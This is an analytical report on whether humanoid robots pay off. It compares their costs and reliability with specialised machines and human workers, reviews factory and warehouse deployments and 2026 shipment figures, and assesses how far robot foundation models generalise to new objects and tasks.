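### When a specialised machine is better

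A humanoid has to beat specialised machines as well as people. Amazon's Vulcan, Boston Dynamics' Stretch and a towel-folding robot from Dyna Robotics are specialised machines, but their jobs all involve some variation.

Vulcan stows goods in crowded fabric shelves, in warehouses that can hold more than a million different products. In March 2025 it stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. Hudson and colleagues found that 86% of the attempts they analysed succeeded. In another 9%, the robot couldn't fit the item in but kept hold of it, so it could send the item back and try again later. Amazon designed Vulcan to run more than 20 hours a day.

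Its hardware looks nothing like a human body. One device turns each item to the right angle while another pulls aside the elastic bands across the shelf. The main arm then pushes the other goods out of the way with a thin metal plank and slides the item in on small conveyor belts built into its gripper. The engineers chose separate devices because the devices can work at the same time and each is more reliable at its own step. A humanoid would have to do much of this one step at a time with two hands.

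Vulcan still depends on people. One person checks the incoming goods for damage and feeds them to three robots, which together stow about 670 items an hour, so one person with three robots does the work of about 2.8 people. Staff also handle the products that Vulcan can't. Digital Commerce 360 reports that Amazon expects Vulcan to handle about 75% of the types of item the company stores. That has been enough for Amazon to plan to install it at more European sites, according to FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers*.

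Stretch, a single large arm on a wheeled base, unloads heavy boxes from shipping containers. Rivière and Denain estimate its price at $300,000 to $500,000, so a specialised machine isn't always cheap, but it appears to unload faster than people do. At $400,000 and 4,000 hours a year for five years, it would cost $20 an hour before upkeep. A purchased Digit would also cost $20 an hour on that schedule, including upkeep, but $40 per human-equivalent hour if it worked at half human speed. Stretch's owner could spend $80,000 a year on upkeep before an hour of its work cost $40. However, Stretch can't navigate to the next container on its own, so an employee has to move it.

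Dyna's robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help. It succeeded 99.4% of the time and worked at about 60% of human speed, so in a day it did as much as a person would in about 14 hours. At a commercial laundry, Dyna's system folded more than 200,000 towels in three months, and 99% of them met the quality standard. The system uses two arms and a robot foundation model, much as a humanoid might, but it doesn't need legs because the towels are brought to it.

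These machines weaken the claim that varied work needs a human-shaped robot. Vulcan handles a very wide range of products, and Dyna's robot handles cloth, which lies differently each time. Both rely on learned software. Better AI therefore doesn't necessarily give humanoids an advantage, because the same models can also make a tabletop arm more useful.

Engineers can also change the job to suit the machine. Activant Capital's *Robots* (2026) gives the example of the LaserWeeder, which a tractor pulls across a field. It kills 100,000 weeds an hour with lasers and cuts the cost of weeding by 80%. A humanoid would pull the weeds out one at a time. Amazon similarly spent a decade redesigning its warehouses around wheeled robots. It now has more than a million robots, which save it an estimated $4 billion a year, Prof G Media reports. That is about $4,000 a year per robot, and at that rate a $200,000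 humanoid would take 50 years to pay for itself.

### Old buildings, legs and mass production

Supporters of humanoids reply that few companies can rebuild their premises as Amazon did. McKinsey considers the human shape an advantage in existing buildings and at industrial sites with stairs and catwalks.

This argument is good where the building will stay as it is for years, but weaker in industries that regularly rebuild their production lines. Prof G Media notes that many factories do so every six to eight years to make new models. A humanoid that arrives just after a refit may work its whole five-year life before the next one, but if it arrives near the end of the cycle, it has to compete with whatever machines the engineers could design into the new line.

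Many existing buildings have flat floors, where a wheeled base is usually enough. Understanding AI reports that wheels cost less to design and make than legs, and that a wheeled robot stays upright if it loses power. Legs need motors and precision gears at the hips, knees and ankles, and Denain and Rivière say those gears are the component most likely to limit humanoid production. Legged robots also spend more time charging. According to McKinsey, most humanoids run for two to four hours on a battery. Denain and Rivière give 10 to 20 hours for wheeled robots, though many of those only carry things.

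Legs therefore increase the purchase price, upkeep and energy use, and they reduce the working hours over which the owner can spread those costs. Installation also costs more if the customer has to fence the robot off in case it falls. The owner gets little in return on a flat floor, but a wheeled robot can't do the job where there are stairs or rough ground.

Mass production could narrow the price gap between a humanoid and simpler machines. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, compared with 570,000 robot arms. Chinese companies sell four-legged robots for over 90% less than Boston Dynamics does, and humanoid prices may fall in a similar way. McKinsey puts the cost of making today's prototypes at $150,000 to $500,000 and thinks it must fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 for humanoids to compete across most industries. Some Chinese humanoids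 already sell for less than $10,000, but they can carry almost nothing.

A lower purchase price would cut the cost per hour by a smaller percentage. If Digit cost $35,000 instead of $200,000 and nothing else changed, its five-year total would fall from $400,000 to $235,000. At 120 hours a week, the cost per hour would drop from about $13 to $7.60. Software and maintenance would make up more than three quarters of that $235,000, so they would have to become cheaper too. Mass production would also lower the price of the motors and gears in robot arms, so a machine with fewer joints would probably still be cheaper than a humanoid made in the same numbers, though a custom machine that sells only a few dozen units might not.

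### How many jobs a humanoid has to do

A humanoid might also earn its higher price by doing several jobs. It could unload a delivery in the morning, move bins in the afternoon and stack boxes at night, while three specialised machines would each stand idle for most of the day. Whether this pays depends on the cost of setting up each job:

jobs needed = humanoid's cost before setup / (specialised machine's full cost per job − humanoid's setup cost per job)

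Under Agility's purchase terms, the humanoid costs $380,000 over five years, plus $20,000 to set up each job. If a specialised machine costs $150,000 per job over the same period ($60,000 for the machine, $60,000 for setup and $30,000 for upkeep), the formula puts the break-even point at 2.9 jobs. For two jobs, the humanoid costs $420,000 and the specialised machines cost $300,000. For three, the humanoid is slightly cheaper, at $440,000 compared with $450,000.

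But a person can switch between jobs too. Suppose each of the three jobs takes a person two hours a day, 250 days a year. At $30.50 an hour, a worker would do all three for about $229,000 over five years, roughly half the cost of the humanoid. To cost less than the worker, the humanoid has to replace about 55 hours of human work a week. A robot that works 120 hours a week at half human speed can replace only 60. The customer would need at least three jobs that together take a person between 55 and 60 hours a week and don't all need doing at the same time.

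That is a very narrow target, but it widens quickly if the robot improves. At full human speed, the humanoid could replace up to 120 hours of work a week instead of 60. At $35,000, it would need to do only two jobs to cost less than the specialised machines. With three jobs, it would have to replace about 35 hours of human work a week, less than one full-time post, to cost less than the worker.

The result is just as sensitive to setup costs. If engineers had to spend $100,000 preparing a $200,000 humanoid for each job, it would have to do eight jobs before it cost less than the specialised machines. The total bill would be almost $1.2 million, and the robot would have to replace 149 hours of human work a week to be cheaper than human labour. At half speed, it could replace only about 60 hours. If setup cost $150,000 per job, the humanoid would never become cheaper than the specialised machines,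 however many jobs it did.

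## Where humanoids do paid work, and how many are sold

To judge whether a humanoid is worth its cost at a real site, an outsider needs to know how much work it does, how often it fails and how often people step in. Companies usually publish the amount of work, sometimes the failure rate, and almost never how often people step in.

The market-research seller New Market Pitch, in its *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker*, looked for deployments it could verify between October 2023 and April 2026. It found only one humanoid, Agility's Digit, with credible evidence of productive work for several customers. These are the sites with the most published detail, including some trials that nobody may have paid for:

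| Robot and site | Job | Robots | Published results | Does a customer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, GXO warehouse, US | Moving bins from wheeled robots to conveyors | Unclear | Over 100,000 bins in about a year | Yes |
| Digit, Toyota, Canada | Unloading bins from automated carts | 3, then 7 | None | Yes |
| Digit, Schaeffler, US | Carrying 25-pound baskets of bearing parts | Unclear | Two four-hour shifts a day | Unclear |
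| Figure 02, BMW, US | Loading sheet metal for welding | 2 | Over 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours | Unclear |
| HMND 01, Siemens, Germany | Moving bins from stacks to conveyors | 1 | 60 moves an hour, over 90% success | Two-week trial |
| Galbot, pharmacy warehouse, China | Picking boxes of medicine | Unclear | About 40 seconds a box, less at newer sites | In regular use, terms unclear |
| Xiaomi's humanoids, its own car factory | Fitting nuts, sorting console covers | 2 | 98% success on nuts, one eight-hour shift | No outside customer |

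### Customers that have kept Digit

The logistics company GXO rents Agility's Digit robots for a warehouse that handles orders for the clothing brand Spanx, under a multi-year agreement signed in June 2024. In November 2025 Agility announced that the robots had moved more than 100,000 bins, a figure GXO endorsed.

A robot that moved one bin a minute would move 100,000 in about 1,670 hours, or 42 forty-hour weeks. However many Digits shared the job, GXO got roughly what one fairly slow robot could do in a year of single shifts. The contract is better evidence of commercial value than the total, because it shows that a customer was willing to pay for the work. But it runs for several years, so it isn't yet known whether GXO would renew it.

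Toyota's Canadian subsidiary comes closest to a renewed contract. It tried three Digit robots for a year at the plant that makes the RAV4, then signed a commercial agreement for seven in February 2026. It isn't clear whether Toyota paid for the trial, and seven robots are a very small fleet for a car plant, but publicity alone seems unlikely to explain the decision.

At Schaeffler, Digit took over the work of one employee, who moved to inspecting parts. If Agility's contractor watched only one Digit there, the factory needed as many people as before. Schaeffler owns a stake in Agility, so its decision to keep the robot is weaker evidence than Toyota's. Mercedes-Benz and Hyundai have also invested in the makers of the humanoids they are trying, according to New Market Pitch.

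Galbot's pharmacy robots have also moved from trials to regular operation with the Chinese delivery company Meituan, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). A robot takes 40 seconds to pick a box, or about 90 boxes an hour. A slow robot can still be useful in a pharmacy if orders are infrequent, because a shop that stays open all night would otherwise have to pay someone to wait for them.

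### Keeping up with a production line

Mistakes and delays matter more in a car factory, because they hold up the next station. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, Figure 02 humanoids took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture for conventional robot arms to weld. The humanoids had to place each part to within 5 millimetres.

Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports 1,250 hours of running time over an 11-month deployment. In *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Torka confirms for BMW that the robots supported the production of more than 30,000 cars. Assembly Magazine (2025) describes the project as a pilot with two robots.

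Figure set three targets. The robots had to finish each cycle in 84 seconds, load all three parts correctly more than 99% of the time, and get through a shift without anyone pausing or resetting them. In its account, Figure doesn't say whether the robots met any of these targets. New Market Pitch lists the 99% accuracy as an achievement, but Figure presents it only as a goal.

The published totals don't show that the robots kept up with the line for whole shifts. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, which matches the number of cars. Over 1,250 hours, that averages about one cycle every 150 seconds, nearly twice the 84 seconds allowed. The robots may have kept pace whenever the line was moving and waited the rest of the time, or the 1,250 hours may include testing.

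The 1,250 hours are also only 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of weekdays for one robot. Agility assumes in its business plan that a Digit will last 25 times as long. The forearm was the part that failed most often at BMW. Figure had put a circuit board and moving cables into a tight, hot space there, and it removed both from its next model.

Figure then retired the robots. BMW has started a second project with the newer Figure 03, which will take unsorted parts out of large containers and arrange them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. The second project suggests that the pilot went reasonably well, but it isn't a renewed contract for the original job, and neither company mentions in its account what BMW paid, if anything.

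Siemens tested a wheeled humanoid at its electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, for two weeks in January 2026. The robot, made by a British startup called Humanoid, lifted bins off a stack, carried them to a conveyor and set them down where workers could collect them. It worked for more than eight hours at 60 moves an hour and succeeded in over 90% of its attempts, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant* (2026).

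A success rate of "over 90%" can still mean many failures. At 91%, the robot would have needed about 66 attempts an hour to complete 60 moves, so it would have failed about six times an hour, or nearly 50 times in a shift. The robot loses only a few seconds if it misses a grip and tries again, but somebody has to come over if it drops the bin. The companies haven't published how many failures were of each kind, and they gave no timetable for selling the system.

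### Xiaomi's results from March to November

The Chinese phone and car maker Xiaomi has reported on the same factory several times, so its results show how one job improved. In March 2026, two of its humanoids fitted self-tapping nuts for three hours in what the company called an internship, according to TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026). eWeek's *Xiaomi’s New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial* reports a cycle time of 76 seconds and a success rate of 90.2%.

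An eight-hour shift fits 379 cycles of 76 seconds. If 9.8% of them failed, the robots would make about 37 mistakes, or one every 13 minutes. A person fixing these mistakes could hardly do any other work properly, even if each fix was quick.

By July the success rate had risen to 98%, which TechNode (2026) reports was one percentage point below that of human workers. If the cycle time stayed the same, that works out to about eight mistakes per shift, compared with about four for a person.

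Small gains at this level make a large difference to staffing. If every mistake takes someone two minutes to fix, then by the fan-out formula one person could support at most seven workstations at the March success rate and 32 at the July rate. Queues would lower both numbers, but the ratio between them would still be large. The ratio would also change if some mistakes never led to a help call, because the robot corrected them itself or nobody noticed a badly fitted nut until later.

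The 98% figure warrants caution. Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* notes that Xiaomi's July update gave no cycle time, so the robots may have slowed down. Parolari (2026), in *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela*, adds that the figure applied to one task and that people still had to intervene. On two newer jobs, sorting flexible covers for the centre console and folding empty parts boxes, the robots succeeded 90% of the time.

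In November, Xiaomi announced that its robots had sorted console covers for a full eight-hour shift. Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026) reports that they met the day's production requirement. Xiaomi said the robots detected and corrected their own errors without human help. But *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026) reports that the company didn't disclose how many covers they sorted or how often they succeeded. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the robots had become more reliable since July or whether the requirement was easy to meet.

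Xiaomi makes the robots and owns the factory, so no outside customer had to be persuaded to pay for them. The results are therefore weak evidence that using robots for this job is profitable, although they are good evidence that robots can improve quickly at one job.

Other Chinese makers have published less about individual sites. Galbot announced successful tests on production lines at the battery maker CATL in March 2026, according to Counterpoint Research (2026), but without a speed or a failure rate, it is unclear what counted as success. AgiBot's first workstation at one factory took about four months to start work, and copies took one to two weeks each, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). The shorter times are for repeats of the same job, so they are a poor guide to how long a different job would take.

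### Figure's 81-hour livestream

In May 2026 Figure livestreamed its humanoids sorting packages for more than 81 hours. The robots handled over 100,000 packages at about three seconds each.

Handling 100,000 packages in 81 hours works out to an average of 2.9 seconds each, so there can't have been many long stoppages. In June 2025, Figure had shown an earlier robot doing the same job for an hour at about four seconds per package. In a year, the time per package fell by about a quarter and the demonstration became more than eighty times longer. The longer run is the more impressive change, because most of the earlier demonstrations didn't show endurance.

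Figure's livestream is probably the best public evidence that a humanoid can do a narrow handling job quickly for days, but it didn't take place at a customer site. Figure could choose the packages and how fast they arrived, and sorting errors didn't delay any deliveries. Its engineers could also be on hand for the entire run, which they can't be at hundreds of warehouses. The livestream also didn't test whether a customer would find the robot worth a monthly fee.

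A customer would also compare the robot with other ways of sorting packages. Part of the job is turning each package so that a scanner can read its label, but many sorting centres use scanners that read several sides at once, which removes much of the need for turning. A humanoid might be worth having where there is no room for such a scanner, or where packages arrive in a heap, but that is a smaller market than package sorting as a whole.

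### What these jobs have in common

In almost all of these jobs, the robot picks up one of a limited set of objects and puts it in a specific place. The objects' positions and shapes vary slightly, which is awkward for a conventional arm that repeats one fixed movement. For example, a stack of bins gets shorter as the robot unloads it, metal sheets don't hang in exactly the same place on a rack, and a flexible cover bends. But the robot stays in one small area, handles objects specified in advance, and does no other job that day.

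New Market Pitch found that every deployed humanoid does one narrow task per installation, and that every documented one in an American factory works inside a cage or a separate zone. It concludes that safety rules hold humanoids back more than the limits of their AI do. That seems only partly right. A cage stops a robot from walking around a factory to help where it is needed. But a robot that fails on one bin in ten would be a nuisance even without a cage, and safety certification wouldn't help it learn a second job.

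The sites also provide little evidence that the robots need legs. Figure estimates that its robots walked just over 200 miles during 1,250 hours at BMW. That is about 260 metres an hour, so they spent most of their time standing or taking a few steps between a rack and a fixture. The robot at Siemens had wheels. Even in Xiaomi's eight-hour shift, a humanoid upper body on a wheeled base helped the legged robots handle materials.

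None of this refutes the case for narrow autonomy, which requires only that some jobs suit it. But the companies have found few such jobs so far, and most involve moving bins or parts in the car industry.

The second and third premises remain almost untested on working humanoids, because none of these sites has published a rate of help calls. Xiaomi claims there were none, but only for a single eight-hour shift. Figure set a target for interventions but left the number out of its results. A site can also depend on remote operators far more than its results suggest. New Market Pitch reports that the Canadian company Sanctuary AI mostly teleoperated its robots at the car-parts maker Magna, so results from that site would reflect the operators' skill as much as the robots'.

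### Sales by use

Sales have grown much faster than the evidence of useful work. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). Shipments in the third quarter alone were about equal to those in all of 2025.

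Other firms get different totals. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that for the first half of 2026, Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoids worldwide and Counterpoint more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Figures from the research firm IDC, in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), imply a world total of about 24,000. The totals may differ because the firms disagree about whether to include small or wheeled robots. They all agree that most of the robots come from China and that sales have multiplied within a year.

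Counterpoint also broke down the first half's shipments by use:

| Use | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, performance, research and data production | Over 60% | 14,000 |
| Serving and guiding visitors | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

Humanoids earn money for their owners as entertainment, for example by dancing at shopping centres. Companies in China rent out AgiBot's small X2 robots for shows. This work doesn't replace manual labour, and its appeal may fade as audiences get used to it.

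Research laboratories and universities buy humanoids to experiment on. Companies that produce training data buy them to record demonstrations, and several Chinese training centres use robots from Leju Robotics for this. The value of that data depends on later robots being able to do useful work, and if they can't, companies will stop buying humanoids to record it. So a large part of the industry's present income comes from people who are still trying to make humanoids useful.

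Humanoids are already commercially valuable to at least one company that sells them, Unitree, without having general-purpose AI or doing much manual work. Unitree shipped more than 7,000 humanoids in the first half, and its strongest position is in research and education. Counterpoint describes the company as consistently profitable, and it has listed its shares in Shanghai. Sales for research and education don't count towards a paying fleet, however.

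The breakdown by use is also uncertain. TechNode (2026) reports that industrial and commercial applications made up more than 70% of shipments in the count of 19,100. "Commercial" may include shows and reception desks, which would explain most of the difference from Counterpoint. IDC (2026) put over 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours, close to the total of about 82% for Counterpoint's equivalent categories.

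### Robots that greet visitors

Most of the recent growth comes from robots that deal with the public. Infox.ru reports that AgiBot could have nearly 1,000 robots in the theme parks of the Chinese company Chimelong by the end of 2026. UBTech shipped about 1,000 robots in the first half of the year and about 3,200 in the third quarter, as its share of world shipments rose from 4.4% to 19.8%. Infox.ru attributes UBTech's growth to a new series of lifelike robots that interact with visitors, though the company has mostly been known for its factory robots.

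Greeting people is easier for today's robots than handling objects. AI models are good at conversation, and a guide that gives a poor answer or stops for a minute does little harm. If parks keep paying for robot guides after the first year, these could become the first fleet of humanoids to earn money.

It is unclear whether robots in parks would count as evidence for the larger argument. A park may be paying for an attraction rather than a worker. If it is paying for a robot to answer visitors' questions, a screen with a microphone could give the same answers for much less. The test would be whether the park employs fewer guides or sells more tickets because of the robots, but no such figures seem to be public.

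### Robots shipped and robots at work

Counterpoint's shares imply that about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026. New Market Pitch estimated in April that the working fleets it could document totaled only a few hundred robots worldwide.

The two numbers measure different things. Some of the 4,000 arrived after April, and Chinese factories may use robots productively without publishing evidence that New Market Pitch would accept. But a robot also counts as shipped to manufacturing if it spends the year learning to pick up a part. Ethan Qi of Counterpoint said in December that use in factories and warehouses was still mainly experimental. The number doing regular productive work is therefore probably well below the number shipped for it.

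Tesla has built its Optimus humanoids for use in its own factories, but when it reported results for the last quarter of 2025, it said they were collecting data rather than doing productive work, according to New Market Pitch. The research firm Omdia estimates that Tesla and Figure each shipped at most a few hundred humanoids in 2025, while AgiBot and Unitree each shipped over 5,000 (Fortune, 2026).

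### Large orders and their conditions

In November 2026 GXO agreed with the American company Apptronik on a plan for up to 1,000 of its Apollo humanoids over four years. The robots would pick goods, move bins, pack and sort. The plan depends on trials in working warehouses that begin in 2027, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). GXO will judge each use separately against targets for productivity and safety. If the robots meet those targets, the first deployment would follow in North America in late 2027.

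GXO began working with Apptronik in 2024, so even on this schedule the first proper deployment will come more than three years later. That is a reasonable pace for new warehouse equipment, but it would be wrong to count the 1,000 robots as sold. One of Agility's customers has ordered 1,000 Digits for 2027, which is a firmer commitment, though that customer has ties to Agility.

Toyota's plan to deploy 400,000 robots includes robots other than humanoids and replacements for existing equipment, according to The Village Україна's *Toyota планує залучити 400 тисяч роботів для роботи на своїх заводах* (2026), and 250,000 of the machines would go to Toyota's suppliers. Infox.ru exaggerates the plan by describing all 400,000 as humanoids. Toyota plans to spend up to $6.4 billion a year on automation from 2028. At Digit's purchase price of $200,000, that would buy at most 32,000 humanoids a year,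 leaving nothing for installation, and buying 400,000 would take more than 12 years. Unless humanoid prices fall a long way, most of Toyota's new robots will have to be cheaper machines.

### Forecasts and results

Recent forecasts of total sales have, if anything, been too low. In June 2026 Fortune reported that Morgan Stanley expected sales of about 28,000 humanoids in China that year. IDC's count for China had already passed 19,000 by the end of that month. In August Counterpoint predicted more than 50,000 shipments worldwide in 2026. To reach that, makers need to ship about 12,000 in the last quarter, fewer than they shipped in the third.

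A manufacturer's own forecast looks less reliable. In July, AgiBot expected to ship between 40,000 and 50,000 robots in 2026. By the end of September it had shipped about 14,300 humanoids, according to Counterpoint. To reach even the low end of its forecast with humanoids alone, it would have to ship nearly 26,000 more in three months, well above the whole industry's total for the third quarter. AgiBot may have been counting other kinds of robot as well, but either way its forecast is a poor guide to the humanoid market.

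Forecasts of what humanoids will do are harder to meet than forecasts of how many will ship. In *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, Counterpoint Research predicts that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry will account for 72% of new installations in 2027. Factories and warehouses accounted for 18% in the first half of 2026, so their share would have to quadruple in about a year, while demand from parks and shops is also growing quickly. Counterpoint expects factory and warehouse use to increase in the first half of 2027, led by logistics companies, electronics makers and carmakers.

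IDC forecasts annual shipments of more than 510,000 humanoids by 2030. Reaching that from 50,000 in 2026 requires growth of about 79% a year, much slower than the current rate. Laboratories, data centres for robot training and theme parks are unlikely to want half a million new humanoids every year, so the forecast depends on factories, warehouses or homes finding far more work for them than they have so far.

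## How far skills carry over to new objects, new places and longer tasks

Most humanoids at work today repeat one movement with one kind of object. To find jobs for many more, makers need robots that keep working when the objects, surroundings or task change. Brooks told Scientific American that when people see a robot do one thing well, they mistakenly assume it has a person's general competence.

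### Four kinds of change

Suppose a robot has learned to fold T-shirts on one table in a laundry. It could then meet:

- a new background, such as a different table or different lighting
- a new object of a known type, such as a T-shirt in an unfamiliar fabric
- a new type of object, such as a fitted sheet
- a new task, such as putting the shirts on hangers

A new background, or even a change in lighting, could once make a robot demonstration fail. In March 2026 Generalist, a startup that trains robot foundation models, had a pair of robot arms pack a phone at an Nvidia conference, though they had not been trained in the exhibition hall. Its chief executive, Pete Florence, told Understanding AI (2026) that coping with a new background is now basically solved, at least for his company. Holson, however, told Scientific American that the household skills Physical Intelligence demonstrated might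 fail with a different table, different lighting and a different sock.

The evidence is weaker for humanoids that walk. In *LocoManiLab*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on household tasks, mostly with a simulated Unitree G1. The models generally succeeded less often as the scene's appearance changed more, and their success rates dropped sharply on unfamiliar tasks and in unfamiliar rooms. The models that did best on familiar tasks mostly stayed ahead on unfamiliar ones. A buyer could therefore use results on familiar tasks to choose a model, but not to predict how often it would fail in a new building.

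In an unfamiliar home, both the surroundings and the objects are new to a robot. In September 2026 Figure published results for its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that the robots had never been in. The humanoids tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and they completed the whole task in 56% of trials (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). A version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed the task in only 9%. This is probably the best public evidence that humanoids can do housework in an unfamiliar home, though few customers would accept a robot that left 44% of its jobs unfinished.

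Robots handle new objects of a familiar type fairly well. Rivière and Denain report that a Physical Intelligence model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. But an object's condition can matter as much as its type. A nearly full dishwasher is harder to load than an empty one, and dried food is harder to wipe off a plate than fresh food. Rivière and Denain found no tests of such differences.

New types of object are harder. Florence gave the example of a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with an open zip and then gets a backpack with buckles. According to Understanding AI, it is unclear whether any current robot could handle the change. But Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a robot that adapted to new tools after training on five minutes of demonstrations of sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When the researchers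 gave it a banana, it swept with the banana. When they gave it a dustpan, it scooped the block up and tipped it into the bowl, which nobody had demonstrated. These are selected examples with no success rate, so they show that a robot can sometimes improvise but not how often.

Success at new tasks is the newest and least certain result. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports "first signs" that a model can recombine skills to do tasks that were not in its training data, such as using unfamiliar kitchen appliances. The model also folded laundry with a robot for which the company had no folding data. This is probably more an example of transfer to a new robot than to a new task, since the model could have learned folding from other robots' data.

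### Teaching a task with an hour of data, or one example

If robots can't yet do a new task without being taught, the next best thing is for teaching them to take very little effort. Three models released in 2026 made substantial progress toward that.

In April Generalist announced GEN-1, which reached 99% success at servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. The company's previous model averaged 64% on the same three jobs, and a model without pretraining averaged 19%. GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each job. Generalist had pretrained it on half a million hours of data from people doing ordinary activities with recording devices on their hands. None of that data came from robots, so GEN-1 had to learn both the new job and how to control the robot's body from the single hour. It also folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models.

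Generalist also published long runs without intervention, which are better evidence of reliability than a rounded percentage. GEN-1 packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row. A robot with a 99% success rate would almost never do that, and GEN-1's failure rate on blocks is probably below one in 600. The run of 100 phones is weaker evidence, because a robot with a 97% success rate would complete it about once in 20 tries. Generalist acknowledges that some tasks it attempted fell short of 99%, and that robots would need a higher success rate or more speed to be useful in some jobs.

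In August the company announced GEN-1.5, which can attempt a task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. Engineers put the recording into the model's input, next to the live camera images, and the model continues with no further training. This method, called in-context learning, resembles giving a chatbot one worked example before asking a question. Over ten short tasks, such as unscrewing a jar lid or taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded 59% of the time. When the researchers briefly trained the model on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, the success rate rose to 83%.

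Neither rate is close to what a customer needs. If a ten-second task fails 41% of the time and the robot can't recover alone, someone has to step in about every 25 seconds. Generalist says the tasks are simple and short, and that skills learned from one example are more brittle than trained ones.

Skild AI, another startup, tried much longer tasks. Its S1 model takes one video of a person doing a job and attempts the same job with robot arms. Skild AI's *Introducing S1* shows it potting a plant, cooking a pancake, making filter coffee and assembling a kit, none of which appeared in its training data. The tasks lasted up to ten minutes and involved dozens of steps. The robot began potting the plant 11 minutes after the team started recording the demonstration.

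The videos are more impressive than the measured reliability. On a set of unfamiliar tasks, a model of this type averaged 66% success per step, compared with 9% for a similar model that received written instructions instead of a video. A person stepped in after each failure so that the researchers could grade the remaining steps. At 66% per step, a person would have to step in about eight times during a 24-step task, and the robot would finish without help only about once in 20,000 attempts. S1 itself may do better, because Skild AI ran the comparison with models trained on a subset of its data. The tasks in the videos may also have been easier than average. A complete unaided run therefore seems possible but far from typical.

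S1 seems to do more than copy the movements in the video. Performance held up when the researchers moved the objects by up to 30 centimetres or swapped them for different ones with the same use. It fell substantially only when the new arrangement forced the robot to do half the actions with its other arm. In one test, the video showed a watering can but the robot had only a cup of water, so it used the cup.

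Conventional training still produces a more reliable robot. Skild AI estimates that one video is worth about 380 teleoperated demonstrations, but the conventionally trained model reached 86% with 2,000 demonstrations. Paying customers also mostly get the conventional method. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service for outside developers in October. Developers upload data from their own application and train the model on it before they use it.

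The companies disagree about how much data a robot needs to learn a task. Skild AI estimates tens to hundreds of hours for a robot to do a moderately complex task robustly, while Generalist reports 99% success after one hour. The difference may come from the pretraining, or from how much conditions varied during the tests. Skild AI also has a commercial reason to emphasize how much data the alternative to in-context learning requires.

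A team can now get a robot started on a new chore in minutes, but testing whether it is reliable can take much longer. To be reasonably sure that a robot fails less than 1% of the time, a customer needs to see about 300 attempts in a row without a failure. That means an hour of testing for a box that takes 12 seconds to fold, and 50 hours, more than a working week, for a ten-minute chore.

### The Humanoid Olympics

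Holson chose his 15 household challenges in September 2025 because he thought existing methods would fail at them. His blog post, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, asks for an uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot working by itself. The robot may take up to ten times as long as Holson did. One success wins a medal, so the contest measures whether a robot can do a task at all.

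Physical Intelligence completed ten of the challenges within about three and a half months. Scientific American counted 11, probably because the company also showed a robot peeling an orange with a metal tool. The rules forbade tools, and Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) doesn't count the orange as a success.

The robots finished 52% of their attempts, and on average got 72% of the way through a task. Understanding AI reports that they took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of the tasks. Most tasks needed several hours of new recordings. Physical Intelligence also trained a standard vision and language model on the same recordings, without the robot pretraining, and it failed every task. Broad pretraining was therefore essential, but the robots also needed separate practice on each task.

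Other teams have won most of the remaining tasks. The research group IHMC Robotics had already opened the door with a round knob in 18 seconds, and Sunday Robotics rolled up matching socks. In April 2026 the Chinese company Xingdong Era, also known as Robotera, peeled an orange by hand and beat Physical Intelligence's times on the key and sock tasks, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). That leaves a self-closing push door, a dress shirt that the robot must button and hang up, and a stricter version of the key task in which the robot can't put the keys down. Physical Intelligence didn't attempt the shirt because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve, a problem that better software couldn't have fixed.

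In January 2026 Holson replied with 15 harder challenges, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*:

| Category | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs | Catch a thrown egg | Fry an egg and plate it | Separate the yolk |
| Tools | Clean up ketchup completely | Hammer in a nail | Wind and throw a yo-yo |
| Bedroom | Make a bed | Put on a fitted sheet | Put on a duvet cover |
| Fingertips | Open a granola bar | Turn to page 67 of a paperback | Sort a poker hand |
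| Full body | Carry a coffee table with a person | Take out the trash | Get into a car and buckle up |

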